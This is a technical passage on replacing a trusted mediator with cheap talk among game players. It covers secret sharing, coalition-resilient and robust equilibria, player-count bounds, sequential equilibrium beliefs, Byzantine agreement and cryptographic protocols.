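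Ong and colleagues consider simultaneous broadcast a strong and perhaps unrealistic assumption. Fair exchange is difficult because some people get information before others, and simultaneous broadcast removes that difficulty by assumption. For example, it makes tossing a fair coin trivial, although Cleve proved that two parties who can't send messages simultaneously can't do it fairly.

The players must also know one another's payoffs roughly, since α has to satisfy the condition for the player with the strongest temptation. Halpern and Teague think this is reasonable, because the players don't need exact figures, only a small enough α. But a smaller α makes the talk last longer. When u(all) is 1 and u(none) is 0, the average number of rounds equals m, so guarding against a temptation of 1,000 takes an average of 1,000 rounds.

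Halpern and Teague left open whether one protocol could work for all payoffs, a question Asharov and Lindell took up in *Utility Dependence in Correct and Fair Rational Secret Sharing*. The game with the PUNISH action shows that, for three players with only private channels, the protocol must depend on the payoffs.

### Relying on a few honest people

Later protocols did not require simultaneous messages. According to Ong and colleagues, Kol and Naor used ordinary broadcast, in which one person speaks at a time, but achieved only an approximate equilibrium. Ong and colleagues obtain an exact equilibrium with ordinary broadcast by assuming that a few participants are honest and follow the protocol even against their own interest, though nobody needs to know who they are.

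Suppose 100 participants each hold a share of a secret, and any 60 shares reveal it. The first 59 speakers are supposed to announce their shares in turn, and if one refuses, everyone after them stays silent. If all 59 announce, one more share from any of the remaining 41 gives everyone the secret. Selfish people in this last group may keep quiet, since each can already work out the secret from the 59 shares and their own, but an honest one speaks anyway. Codes attached to the shares expose anyone who announces a false one.

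An early speaker learns nothing by refusing, but learns the secret by speaking if at least one of the last 41 is honest. If each participant is honest with probability 10%, the probability that none of the 41 is honest is 0.9⁴¹, or about 1.3%. The early speakers can't learn the secret alone, so it no longer matters how much they would gain by doing so. The talk also has a fixed length of two rounds, because the first 59 can speak in one round and the others in the next.

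The last-round problem disappears because an honest person is willing to speak in the last round without gaining from it. The group must therefore be large enough that an honest person will probably be among the last to speak. If there are three participants and any two shares reveal the secret, only two people come after the first speaker. If each is honest with probability 10%, both are selfish 81% of the time, and in that case the first speaker usually gives the secret away and gets nothing in return.

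## What if players collude or behave unpredictably?

A Nash equilibrium only guarantees that no player gains by deviating alone. Players may also cheat together, or act in ways that their known payoffs don't explain. A protocol that replaces a mediator should ideally withstand both.

### Coalitions

In a 2011 column, Abraham and colleagues give a simple game in which two players can gain by colluding. Every player picks 0 or 1. If all pick 0, each gets 1. If exactly two pick 1, those two get 2 and the others get 0. Otherwise everyone gets 0. Everyone picking 0 is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who switches alone ends up with 0, but any two players can switch together and double their payoffs.

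A strategy profile is k-resilient if no coalition of up to k players can deviate together so that every member gains. It is strongly k-resilient if no joint deviation by such a coalition benefits even one member. For k = 1, both definitions reduce to Nash equilibrium.

Abraham and colleagues used the strong form when they introduced the term in 2006. They had in mind coalitions that one player controls, for instance by hijacking several computers in a network, threatening the other members, or promising them a share of the gains. The others then go along with a plan that doesn't benefit them directly. The strong form protects against more coalitions, but fewer equilibria satisfy it.

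Every game with finitely many players and actions has a Nash equilibrium, but some have none that is 2-resilient, even in the ordinary sense. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, but both players would gain by cooperating. In chicken, the mediator's equal lottery gives each driver 5, but each would get 6 if they agreed to ignore the advice and both yield. The results on cheap talk therefore assume an equilibrium that is resilient with the mediator and address whether talk can preserve that resilience.

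### Why allies must be able to talk

These definitions don't specify whether coalition members can talk privately after agreeing on a plan. A simplified version of an example from Abraham and colleagues shows that this matters.

Players 1 and 2 each privately receive a type, 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally likely. Players 3 and 4 each either name a number or pass. Each gets 1 for passing, gets 5 for naming player 1's type, and loses 5 for naming the wrong number. Players 1 and 2 take no action, and both get player 3's payoff if player 2's type is 0 and player 4's payoff if it is 1.

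If players 3 and 4 both pass, everyone gets 1. If coalition members can agree on a plan only before they learn their types, player 3 has to guess player 1's type. Guessing gives an average of ½ × 5 − ½ × 5 = 0, so passing is better and no coalition of three can gain. But if player 1 can send player 3 a single message revealing the type, player 3 gets 5, and players 1 and 2 each get 5 half the time and 1 otherwise, an average of 3.

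In a variant, players 1 and 2 lose 5 if player 3 names a number when player 2's type is 1. The allies can still gain by talking for longer. Player 2 first reveals player 2's type to player 1, and player 1 reveals player 1's type to player 3 only if player 2's type is 0. Player 3 never learns the winning number when naming it would hurt players 1 and 2, so they don't have to trust player 3.

Players who replace a mediator with cheap talk can always talk to their allies. An equilibrium that fails as soon as allies talk therefore can't survive the replacement. For this reason, Abraham and colleagues let the members of a coalition talk privately without limit, in the mediator game as well. Let t_K be the types of the members of coalition K, and let σ be the equilibrium. Then σ is k-resilient if there is no coalition K of at most k players, no t_K and no joint strategy τ_K, including private talk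 within K, such that

uᵢ(t_K, τ_K, σ₋K) > uᵢ(t_K, σ)

for every member i of K. For the strong form, "every" becomes "some".

Another approach is to prevent allies from talking in secret. According to Abraham and colleagues, *Completely Fair SFE and Coalition-Safe Cheap Talk* (Lepinski, Micali, Peikert and colleagues, 2004) does this with physical devices such as envelopes and ballot boxes. Ordinary computer networks can't provide these devices.

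### Players nobody can predict

Resilience assumes that coalitions deviate only when they gain. Halpern (2008), in *Computer Science and Game Theory*, points to file-sharing networks, where sharing seems to bring a user only disadvantages, such as used bandwidth and the risk of a lawsuit. Almost 70% of users of one network, Gnutella, shared nothing, but others shared files, perhaps because they had unexpected preferences, a faulty computer, or software they didn't understand. Other players may enjoy sabotage.

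A strategy profile is t-immune if no group of up to t players can make any of the others worse off. The 2011 column uses a bargaining game to show how immunity differs from resilience. If all players stay at the table, each gets 2. A player who goes home gets 1, and anyone who stays when someone else leaves gets 0. Everyone staying is k-resilient for every k, because 2 is the highest possible payoff. But it isn't 1-immune, because a single player who leaves reduces the others' payoffs from 2 to 0.

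Immunity is rare in games where the actions themselves do harm. In chicken, a driver who ignores the mediator and always dares leaves an obedient opponent with an expected payoff of 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 0 = 4/3 instead of 5, and no protocol can change that. Immunity suits tasks such as the agreement game with labels G and B, where one dishonest player can't cause a bad outcome when a mediator is present.

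A (k,t)-robust equilibrium combines the two properties. It is t-immune, and there are no separate groups K and T, of at most k and t players, and no strategies τ for them such that every member i of K gains by joining the misbehaviour of T:

uᵢ(τ_K, τ_T, σ for the rest) > uᵢ(σ_K, τ_T, σ for the rest).

T misbehaves in the same way on both sides, but on the left, members of K and T may also share their types and communicate. Robustness requires more than resilience and immunity separately, because an unpredictable player could help a selfish one gain without hurting anybody else. Players in a robust equilibrium would still want to follow it if they found out who the unpredictable players were and what they were doing.

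The definition is so strict that a protocol that involves talk can meet it only if sending messages doesn't lower a player's payoff. Suppose each message slightly lowers its sender's payoff, and player i sends the first one, to player j. If j is an unpredictable player who never communicates, i would do better not to send it. No protocol that involves any talk is then (1,1)-robust, however many players there are.

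Abraham, Alvisi and Halpern mention a milder requirement, under which each player picks the strategy with the best worst-case payoff. Aiyer and co-authors used it to build a cooperative backup system that is a Nash equilibrium if fewer than a third of the computers are faulty. *SNARE* (2026), on reaching agreement among computers, still uses the approximate version of robustness. It requires a protocol to withstand f faulty computers on their own, and also some mixed group of selfish and faulty ones with at least f + 1 members.

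### How many players it takes

Abraham, Dolev and Halpern determined how many players are needed to replace a mediator whose equilibrium is (k,t)-robust. The last two columns give the minimum for one selfish deviator, and for one selfish and one unpredictable deviator.

| Number of players n | What the players also need | What they achieve | k = 1, t = 0 | k = 1, t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n > 3k + 3t | Nothing | Exact implementation, bounded length, payoffs need not be known | 4 | 7 |
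| n > 2k + 3t | A (k+t)-punishment strategy and known payoffs | Exact implementation, no maximum length | 3 | 6 |
| n > 2k + 2t | Broadcast | ε-implementation | 3 | 5 |
| n > k + 3t | Cryptography | ε-implementation | 2 | 5 |
| n > k + t | Cryptography and keys set up in advance | ε-implementation | 2 | 3 |

Secret sharing explains the first three rows. When k = t = 1, the two deviators may work together, so two shares must reveal nothing about a secret. The players therefore hide each secret in a random parabola, which takes three shares to determine. Suppose the secret is 3, the parabola is 3 + 2x + x² modulo 7, and players 4 and 5 lie.

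| Player | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Reported share | 6 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |

With five players, the group must be able to recover the secret despite one lie, so it has to accept any parabola that fits four of the five reports. The reports of players 1, 2, 4 and 5 fit 5 + 6x + 2x², so the group recovers 5 instead of 3, and player 3 looks like the liar. Adding 6 and 5 to their own shares works for every secret, so the two liars don't need to know anyone else's share.

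With six players, the group can insist on a parabola that fits five reports. If one player lies, the other five still agree, and the group carries on. If two lie, the true parabola and the false one each fit only four reports. Everyone can then tell that at least two players lied, so the group turns to its punishment strategy. The saboteur can't trigger the punishment without the selfish player, who doesn't want it to happen.

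With seven players, the five honest reports fit the true parabola. Any other parabola fits at most four reports, two honest and two false, because three honest shares determine the true one. The group therefore recovers the secret without needing a threat of punishment.

In general, n − t reports must fit one curve of degree k + t. Up to k + t of them may be false, so at least n − k − 2t are true. Determining the curve takes at least k + t + 1 true reports, so n > 2k + 3t. An unpredictable player raises the requirement more than a selfish one because threats deter only selfish players. If all deviators are unpredictable, k is 0 and the first two rows are the same.

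Five players can still replace the mediator if they can broadcast. They attach check numbers to the shares, as in the two-round protocol for three players, so the three honest shares are enough to determine the parabola. Because a lie may still escape detection, the result is only an ε-implementation, and Abraham and colleagues leave open whether an exact one is possible. Four players have only two honest shares, which are not enough even with broadcast.

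### When no threat is available

A punishment strategy requires that some players can hurt the others, while immunity requires that no small group can. These requirements conflict in games with few players.

To punish a coalition of k + t players, the remaining n − (k + t) players use a punishment ρ. This fails if t or fewer players remain. In the mediator game, those players could refuse to talk to the mediator and play ρ, and by t-immunity the coalition would still get at least its equilibrium payoff. Without the mediator, the coalition's members can pool their types, work out what the mediator would have told them in that case, and get the same payoff.

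This rules out a (k+t)-punishment strategy whenever n is at most k + 2t. Abraham and colleagues print the bound as 2k + t, but their argument requires k + 2t. Chicken is a counterexample to the printed bound because it has two players and, for k = 1 and t = 0, both drivers daring is a punishment. When k = t = 1, both bounds are three players.

### Why fewer players can't do it

The table's bounds are tight in the sense that, below each one, some game has a robust mediated equilibrium that the players can't reproduce with the means listed. In other games, the players may still be able to reproduce such an equilibrium below the bound.

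Several of the proofs treat a group of players as one. If six players could always replace the mediator without a threat when k = t = 1, three players could do the same by each playing the parts of two, since a single cheat among the three would correspond to a coalition of two among the six. The limits for three players therefore carry over to six, who may need a punishment, a protocol that depends on the payoffs, and talk with no maximum length. Four players similarly form two pairs, and the two-player argument applies because each pair knows everything its members have said or heard.

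The five-player case falls between these and needs a new argument. Abraham and colleagues turn the game into an agreement problem among computers, in which an unpredictable player is an ordinary faulty computer and a selfish player is one that tries to avoid detection.

Each computer starts with 0 or 1 and must decide on 0, 1 or DETECT, which corresponds to punishing. The honest computers must all make the same choice, and they may choose DETECT only if more than t computers are faulty. If they all start with the same number and don't choose DETECT, they must decide on that number.

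With t = 1, five computers can be split into a group A of one computer and groups B and C of two each. A faulty group can simulate any conversation, so it can make another group see the same messages in two different situations.

1. Everyone starts with 0, and A is faulty. Only one computer is faulty, so B and C must decide on 0.
2. A starts with 1, the others start with 0, and B is faulty. C sees the same messages as in situation 1 and decides on 0, so A must also decide on 0.
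3. A and B start with 1, C starts with 0, and C is faulty. A sees the same messages as in situation 2 and decides on 0, so B must too.
4. Everyone starts with 1, and A is faulty. B sees the same messages as in situation 3 and decides on 0. But only one computer is faulty, and B and C both started with 1, so they must decide on 1.

With six computers, A would have two members. B and C could then choose DETECT in situation 1, and the chain would never start.

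The argument also applies to randomized protocols. If the four combinations of starting values are equally likely, some faulty group can cause a failure with probability at least 1/20. Suppose that in the matching game the group gets 42 if it causes a failure, −1 if it is punished, and 1 if it is honest. Cheating then gives it at least 42/20 − 19/20 = 1.15 on average, so the punishment doesn't deter it. With larger payoffs, the gain from cheating can exceed any given ε.

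For four players, a similar argument shows that even cryptography isn't enough unless the players have keys set up in advance.

### Heller's results on coalitions

If all deviators are selfish, t is 0 and the condition in the second row of the table becomes n > 2k, so the coalition must be smaller than half the group. *Minority-proof cheap-talk protocol* (Heller, 2010) constructs a protocol that resists every such coalition for a large set of correlated equilibria, and shows that, in general, no protocol resists a coalition of half the players.

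Abraham and colleagues credit an earlier version of his work with extending Ben-Porath's approach from single deviators to coalitions, but they found problems in its protocol similar to those in Ben-Porath's. They also strengthened the negative result by dropping his assumption that all players stop talking and act at the same time.

The abstract of an earlier version, Heller's *A minority-proof cheap-talk protocol*, describes the protocol as universal, with players talking only in private pairs. It can't be universal in the sense of working for all payoffs, because Abraham and colleagues rule that out for private channels unless n > 3k. The abstract of the published version omits the word "universal".

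### Which coalitions should count?

The two drivers in chicken could both gain by agreeing to yield, but neither would keep the agreement. Their joint deviation still violates resilience. A coalition-proof equilibrium only has to withstand self-enforcing deviations, those from which no smaller group within the coalition would want to make a further self-enforcing deviation.

Moreno and Wooders (1996) extended this idea to correlated equilibrium. They proved that a two-player correlated equilibrium is coalition-proof if no other correlated equilibrium is better for both players. In chicken, the equal lottery fails this test because the drivers could switch to the mediated plan that gives each 5.25 and that both would obey. The mediated plan passes, although it isn't 2-resilient, so coalition-proofness gives a more plausible prediction for drivers who can't make binding agreements.

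Players who replace a mediator with cheap talk may receive their advice in pieces, and allies can share what they have learned at any point. This could let a coalition find a profitable deviation partway through. Heller (2009), in *All-Stage Strong Correlated Equilibrium*, studies this problem for the strong notion, under which no coalition has a joint deviation that benefits all its members. The paper proves that if no coalition can gain before the advice arrives, none can gain later, provided that the allies learn nothing about outsiders' advice beyond what their own advice implies.

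The reason is that agreeing to a plan reveals information. In Heller's example, a mediator picks one of four outcomes with equal probability.

| Player 1's advice | Player 2's advice | Player 3's advice | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | b₁ | c₁ | 10, 10, 10 |
| a₂ | b₁ | c₁ | 20, 5, 5 |
| a₁ | b₂ | c₁ | 5, 20, 5 |
| a₁ | b₁ | c₂ | 5, 5, 20 |

Players 1 and 2 have heard a₁ and b₁, and player 3 has heard nothing yet. They consider a joint deviation with payoffs of 7, 11 and 12. Player 1 expects 20/3 from following the advice, player 2 expects 20/3 before hearing player 1's answer, and player 3 expects 10, so everybody seems to gain by deviating. But player 1 would agree only after hearing a₁. Knowing this, player 2 would agree only after hearing b₁, since otherwise player 2 would expect 35/3, which is more than 11. Player 3 can therefore infer that only the first and last outcomes are possible,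 expects 15 from following the advice, and refuses.

Heller shows that coalition-proofness lacks this protection, using a two-player game adapted from Bloch and Dutta. The mediator's plan gives each player 4 on average, and no other correlated equilibrium gives the first player more. But after one piece of advice, which the first player hears half the time, both players can expect only 2. The first player can then reveal this advice and propose a Nash equilibrium that gives both of them 3. The second player can believe the first, because after the other possible advice the first player expects 6 and wouldn't make the offer. The plan is therefore coalition-proof before the advice arrives but not afterwards.

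Bloch and Dutta (2008), in *Correlated Equilibria, Incomplete Information and Coalitional Deviations*, find that some two-player games have no equilibrium that is coalition-proof after players receive their advice as well as before, which leaves nothing to implement. They also find that such an equilibrium always exists in games that players can solve by repeatedly eliminating dominated strategies.

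The choice between coalition-proofness and the strong form of resilience matters little for the lower bounds. Abraham and colleagues note that their impossibility results also hold for coalition-proof equilibrium, because of the structure of the games they use. The choice matters more for the protocols. Ong and colleagues use coalition-proofness to justify their protocol, which relies on a few honest participants. That is reasonable if the participants are separate people who can't hold one another to a promise. If one person may secretly run several of the participants' computers, the protocol needs the strong form of resilience, because that person can keep the whole coalition to its plan.

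## Would players keep to the protocol after someone deviates?

A Nash equilibrium can rest on a threat that the players would never carry out, because nobody deviates in equilibrium and so nobody has to punish. Geffner and Halpern give an extreme example in *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators*. A threatens to destroy the world unless B pays a dollar. B paying and A leaving the world alone is a Nash equilibrium, although A would hardly carry out the threat.

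In chicken, the threat that both drivers will dare has the same weakness, since either would rather yield. Gerardi credits Ben-Porath with two objections to Bárány's protocol: players may not want to punish, and a receiver may not want to report a lie.

Sequential equilibrium, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced in 1982, excludes such threats. At every point in the game, including points that only a deviation can reach, each player has a belief about what has happened so far, and the player's strategy from there on must be the best one given that belief.

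The beliefs must also be consistent. The analyst checks this by supposing that players sometimes send wrong messages by mistake, so that every possible message has a small positive probability. Bayes' rule then gives a belief after any message, and these beliefs must approach the equilibrium beliefs as the mistakes become rarer. The analyst may choose which mistakes are rarer than others, and the protocols below depend on that choice. *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* adapts this approach to players with limited computing power.

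### A mediator can rely on an empty threat

In an example by Gerardi, even a mediator's plan fails this test. Player 1 is of type A or B and chooses X, Y or Z. Player 2 is of type C or D and takes no action. B and D never occur together, and the other three combinations are equally likely. Player 1's payoff is listed first.

| Types | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 1, 0 | −1, 0 | 0, 2 |
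| A and D | 0, 0 | −1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| B and C | −1, −1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

The mediator recommends X if the reports are A and C or B and D, Z if they are A and D, and Y if they are B and C. An honest player 2 of type C gets 0 or 1 with equal probability, an average of ½. Claiming to be D gives 2 if player 1 is A and −1 if player 1 is B, which is also ½ on average, so type C has no reason to lie.

But a player 1 of type B who hears "X" knows that player 2 lied, and would choose Y because it gives 1 while X gives −1. Type C would then get 1.5 on average by lying. The plan is a communication equilibrium, but no sequential equilibrium reproduces it, with or without a mediator. The problem can't arise if every combination of types has positive probability, because then nobody learns that someone lied to the mediator.

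### Punishing with an equilibrium

In *Cheap talk in games with incomplete information*, Ben-Porath requires the punishment to be an equilibrium that is worse for every player than the plan. Because it is an equilibrium, a player who expects the others to punish wants to punish too, which makes the threat credible. The condition excludes some plans, such as the one for the reckless driver, and also restricts when the punishment can start. Advice may carry information about the other players' types, so a player who has already received it may no longer find the punishment optimal.

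### Would the players forgive?

If the punishment is worse than the plan for every player, they would all like to cancel it. They can still talk, so after a lie one of them can propose starting again, and all of them gain if the others agree and the liar follows the plan.

Sequential equilibrium doesn't address whether players would jointly abandon a punishment, because it considers only deviations by one player at a time. The strategies can have everyone ignore all messages after a lie, as in a babbling equilibrium, so a player who alone proposes ending the punishment achieves nothing. Research on repeated games uses a stricter standard, called renegotiation-proofness. Roughly, an equilibrium meets it if the players never reach a point where they would all prefer another continuation that the same equilibrium allows. A punishment that satisfies Ben-Porath's condition fails this standard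 if returning to the plan is still possible.

The protocol with dummy rounds shows what forgiveness costs. Suppose again that everyone gets 1 if all learn the secret and 0 if nobody does, and that a successful cheat gets m. A round counts with probability α. Suppose also that the players forgive a first lie in a dummy round with probability f and then finish the talk honestly. Cheating brings αm + (1 − α)f on average, which is at most 1 if

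α ≤ (1 − f)/(m − f).

With m = 2 and no forgiveness, α can be at most ½, and at that value the talk takes two rounds on average. If f is ½, the limit on α falls to 1/3 and the average rises to three rounds. If f is 0.9, the limit is 1/11 and the average is eleven rounds. If the players are certain to forgive once, no α works.

Honest players have a reason not to forgive a player who lies. If they forgave every lie, the cheater would keep lying until a round counted, and the honest players would gain nothing by continuing. The danger is that they might forgive one lie if everyone expects that pardon to be the last.

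A punishment that benefits one of the punishers is harder to call off. If the first driver cheats and the punishment is for the second to dare while the first yields, the second driver gets 7, more than any return to the plan would give. Ben-Porath's 1998 theorem allows such punishments. But the second driver would then gain 2 by falsely accusing the first, so the drivers need evidence that both can see, such as the contents of an opened box.

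### What does a strange message mean?

Protocols for four or more players can correct lies without punishing anyone, so they don't rely on a threat that the players might abandon. But a player who receives inconsistent messages must still predict what the others will do next.

Geffner and Halpern illustrate the difficulty with a game in which each of n players picks a number from 1 to n. All of them get 0 if they pick at least n − k different numbers, and 1 otherwise. The mediator randomly assigns each player a different number to pick. Everyone then gets 0, and no coalition of up to k players can change this, because at least n − k other players still pick different numbers.

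With four players and k = 1, three different numbers are enough to give everyone 0. Suppose player 1 should pick 1 but has received contradictory messages during the talk. Player 1 may suspect that the same lie has misled the others, so that two of them will pick the same number. If the others pick 2, 2 and 4, for example, picking 1 gives everyone 0, while picking 2, 3 or 4 at random has a two in three chance of matching one of their numbers and giving everyone 1. If the others all pick different numbers, player 1 gets 0 either way, so even the slightest suspicion that two of them will match is a reason to deviate.

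Obedience is less fragile in Chicken. A driver may suspect that the other's advice comes from an unrelated draw of the equal lottery. If it did, both actions would give 14/3, as they do for a driver without advice. The suspicion therefore reduces the gain from obeying but never makes disobeying better.

A strange message can also seem informative. If the second driver thought that only a reckless opponent would send nonsense, he would have a reason to yield after receiving it, even if he had been advised to dare. So after any messages, a player must believe that the others will complete the protocol correctly whatever that player does, and that the strange messages reveal nothing about the others' types or actions. Geffner and Halpern prove that these two beliefs are enough to make their protocol a sequential equilibrium.

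### Five players and a majority

Gerardi obtains such beliefs with the protocol in which three players send every message. Its four secrets are a random entry x from the list of outcomes and three random reshufflings, φ, τ and σ, which the players apply to x in that order.

| Secret | Players who know it |
|---|---|
| x | 1, 2, 5 |
| φ | 1, 3, 4, 5 |
| τ | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| σ | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

At least three players know each secret, and every player lacks exactly one. Player 1, for example, lacks τ, so players 2, 3 and 4 each send player 1 a single reshuffling that combines τ, σ and a disguise that player 1 doesn't know. Player 1 applies φ and then this reshuffling to x, which gives a code name for the outcome. Players 2, 3 and 4 later send a table that translates the code names into player 1's actions.

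The receiver follows the majority of the three senders. Gerardi justifies this by assuming that the first sender makes a mistake with probability ε³ and each of the others with probability ε², where ε shrinks towards zero. If the first sender disagrees with the other two, either the first made a mistake, with a probability of about ε³, or the other two made the same mistake, with a probability of at most about ε⁴. As ε shrinks, the second probability becomes negligible relative to the first, so the receiver becomes certain that the majority is right.

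When all three messages differ, their likelihood is of order ε⁴ if the first sender is right and ε⁵ if either of the others is, so the receiver believes the first. The receiver then concludes that the right message got through and that everyone else is still following the protocol. If the error rates were equal, the three messages would be equally believable.

The method protects against a single deviator but not against a coalition. It covers games with private information if the mediator's plan is what Gerardi calls regular, meaning that honesty and obedience form a sequential equilibrium in the game with the mediator. The plan with the empty threat isn't regular.

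### Four players with paranoid beliefs

Geffner and Halpern add what they call k-paranoid beliefs to the four phases of computing on shares, which need n > 3k players. Under these beliefs, any coalition of up to k players thinks that outsiders may have lied to its members but never to other outsiders, and that the lies were random and carry no information.

With these beliefs, the outsiders can finish the computation without the coalition, so its members expect that nothing they do will change the outsiders' actions. In the game with numbers, player 1 concludes that the other three hold different numbers and has nothing to gain by deviating.

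The harder step is to show that these beliefs are consistent, because the same assumptions about mistakes must work for every coalition. If the analyst knew which coalition would be lied to, it would be enough to make lies to its members much more likely than other lies. Making all lies equally likely doesn't work for every coalition. Suppose player 1 receives three wrong messages in round 2. All three senders may have lied, or one player may have lied to another in round 1 and the senders may have honestly passed on the resulting nonsense. Since one lie is more likely than three, player 1 would conclude that the others are confused too.

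Geffner and Halpern therefore make early lies far less likely than late ones. A lie in round r has probability m raised to the power −(2n)⁻ʳ, where m grows without limit. With four players, one lie in round 1 has probability m^(−1/8), or m^(−8/64). Three lies in round 2 have probability m^(−3/64), so they become far more likely than the one early lie as m grows. Player 1 now believes that three players lied only to player 1. The proof allows for only n lies in a round, although n players can send n(n − 1) messages. Replacing 2n with a larger number, such as 2n², fixes this gap.

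Sequential equilibrium allows such beliefs but doesn't make them plausible. A player who receives nonsense from three people might more naturally suspect a single faulty computer. In the game with numbers, that suspicion would break the equilibrium.

Geffner and Halpern state that sequential equilibria with a mediator produce exactly the communication equilibria, but this requires that every combination of types can occur. Without that condition, Gerardi's plan with the empty threat is a counterexample. Adding two players with no types, actions or stakes extends the example to four players, and still no sequential equilibrium produces the plan.

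### Four players, eleven protocols and a confession

Laclau and colleagues rely on a more ordinary belief, that one person lied. They run eleven versions of Bárány's protocol in parallel, which ensures that nobody notices a lie until the talk is almost over and that one version always remains usable.

In the main version, only one of Bárány's two senders sends the message. The other sends a random reshuffling, called a key, to the first sender and the receiver. All three apply the key to the message, and at the end of the talk they announce their results publicly and simultaneously. If someone lied, the results differ. Until then, a false message looks normal, because any message could have been the right one. The key also prevents the announcements from revealing the message to anyone else.

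Six further versions each remove the direct link between one pair of players. In the version that separates players 1 and 2, player 1 sends player 2 a message by giving a random code to player 3 and the coded message to player 4. Players 3 and 4 forward what they received, and only player 2 can combine the two to recover the message.

In the last four versions, one player sends nothing. The others make that player's random choices, and each message comes from only one player. Nobody could detect a lie by the remaining players, so the group uses such a version only after identifying the silent player as the liar.

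The players follow the earliest of the first seven versions that shows no signs of a lie, since a single liar can't have tampered with it without leaving a trace. If all seven show signs of a lie, the players report their messages in one more round, and the liar is supposed to confess.

- **One confession.** The players follow the version in which the player who confessed was silent.
- **Two confessions.** Suppose players 1 and 2 both confess. In the version that separates them, every message passed through player 3 or player 4. These two can trust each other's reports and can work out who lied first. The players follow the version in which that player was silent.
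- **No confession.** The players look for messages that the sender and the receiver report differently. Honest players never contradict one another. The liar must contradict at least two of them, because a liar who contradicted only player 2 would have left no trace in the version that separates the two. If no reports conflict, they are all true and show who lied.

The liar gains nothing by denying the lie and may as well confess. Honest players could still be tempted to interfere, because everyone can now work out their own advice in all eleven versions. Suppose player 1 has lied, and player 2 is a driver in chicken. Player 2's advice is "yield", worth 4, in the version without player 1's messages, and "dare", worth 7, in the version without player 2's. Player 2 could try to switch versions by falsely confessing. But player 1 confesses too, and players 3 and 4 then discover that player 1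 lied first, so the group still uses the version without player 1's messages. If player 2 submits a false report without confessing, player 1's is the only confession, and the group uses the same version.

Laclau and colleagues call the beliefs they use "super plausible", and these require less of a player than paranoia does. Players don't need a theory of who lied to whom, because the evidence identifies the liar. If the evidence points to more liars than the protocol allows for, they play an arbitrary Nash equilibrium.

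The 2024 text uses public announcements and proves its result for perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which requires players to behave optimally after a deviation but restricts their beliefs less than sequential equilibrium does. The revised abstract by Laclau and colleagues states the result for sequential equilibrium with private messages only.

### Agreeing without public announcements

Four players who can't make public announcements need a way to agree, through private messages, on what one of them said. *A Byzantine Agreement Protocol for Game Theorists* (Āzacis and Vida, 2025) starts from a 1982 protocol by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease. The sender privately gives a message to each of the other three players, the forwarders, who then tell one another what they heard. Each forwarder chooses the majority of the three versions they hold, and the sender chooses the majority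 of the three messages they sent. If only one player cheats, all four choose the same message.

Paranoid beliefs don't suffice here. Suppose a forwarder hears 0 from the sender and 1 from both other forwarders, so the majority is 1. A paranoid forwarder believes that the sender told everyone 0 and that both other forwarders lied only to this forwarder. The forwarder therefore expects the others to choose 0 and believes that choosing 1 would break the agreement.

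If the forwarders instead always trusted what the sender told them directly, a dishonest sender could tell each of them something different, and they would choose differently. In Geffner and Halpern's own protocol, a player who has been lied to only has to choose an action, and believes that the others can manage without that player's help. Here the player also has to match the others' choice.

Āzacis and Vida choose different probabilities for the mistakes. For a message of one bit, they have these orders of magnitude, with ε again shrinking towards zero:

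| Mistake | Probability |
|---|---|
| The sender gives all three forwarders the same wrong bit | ε⁴ |
| A forwarder passes on a wrong bit to another | ε⁸ |
| The sender gives one forwarder a wrong bit | ε¹³ |
| The sender gives two forwarders a wrong bit | ε¹⁴ |
| Two forwarders pass on wrong bits to the third | ε¹⁶ |

The forwarder who heard 0 from the sender and 1 from both other forwarders now thinks it more likely that the sender sent out different bits than that both forwarders lied. This forwarder therefore expects the others to follow the majority and choose 1. A forwarder who hears 0 from the sender, 0 from one forwarder and 1 from the other thinks the one who said 1 lied, and expects everyone to choose 0.

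The first row of the table matters if a forwarder already knows what the sender should have said. Suppose the sender should have said 0, but the forwarder hears 1 from the sender, 1 from one forwarder and 0 from the other. The sender may have told everybody 1 and one forwarder made a mistake, which has probability ε¹². Or the sender may have told only two forwarders 1, which has probability ε¹⁴. The first explanation is more likely, so the forwarder still expects everyone to choose 1.

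For longer messages, players take the majority of each bit separately. A player who holds the versions 00, 01 and 10 chooses 00, because the majority is 0 for each bit. Whatever messages the players have sent or received, each of them believes that all four will choose the same message.

The method also removes the need, in Gerardi's protocol, for players to make announcements to two or three others at once when choosing their secrets. The four-player method is enough for an announcement to three others. To announce a number to two others, a player splits it into two random parts that add up to it. The three players agree on one part with the help of the fourth player and on the other with the help of the fifth, so neither helper learns the number.

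## Can cryptography make up for too few players?

Two drivers have no helpers to outvote a liar, and they can't create private advice by plain talk because both know every message. The second obstacle exists because we assume that players can work out everything that follows from the messages they see. Cryptography removes this assumption. Although an encrypted message determines its content, a reader without the key would take far too long to find it.

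Ronen Gradwohl, Noam Livne and Alon Rosen illustrate this with a small game in *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols*. Player 1 picks a random string x and sends f(x), where f is a function that anyone can compute but nobody can reverse in practice. Player 2 then names a string and gets 1 if it is x and −1 otherwise, while player 1 gets the opposite. With unlimited time, player 2 could always win by trying every string, but with a real computer player 2 does hardly better than guessing at random.

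A lucky guess is always possible, so the equilibrium has to be approximate. In a computational Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than a negligible amount by switching to a strategy whose computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length. A gain is negligible if, as the key gets longer, it shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of the key length.

*Correlation through Language Games* (Blume, 2025) studies public conversations in which players differ in the messages they can produce and understand, and don't fully know one another's limits. In the game of chicken, such conversations can produce every correlated equilibrium without encryption.

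### Drawing advice from an encrypted list

In 2000, Dodis, Halevi and Rabin proved in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem* that two players with limited computing power can get the payoffs of any correlated equilibrium by talking. Their protocol needs a kind of encryption that lets anyone turn an encrypted message into a fresh encryption of the same message, without the key and without reading it.

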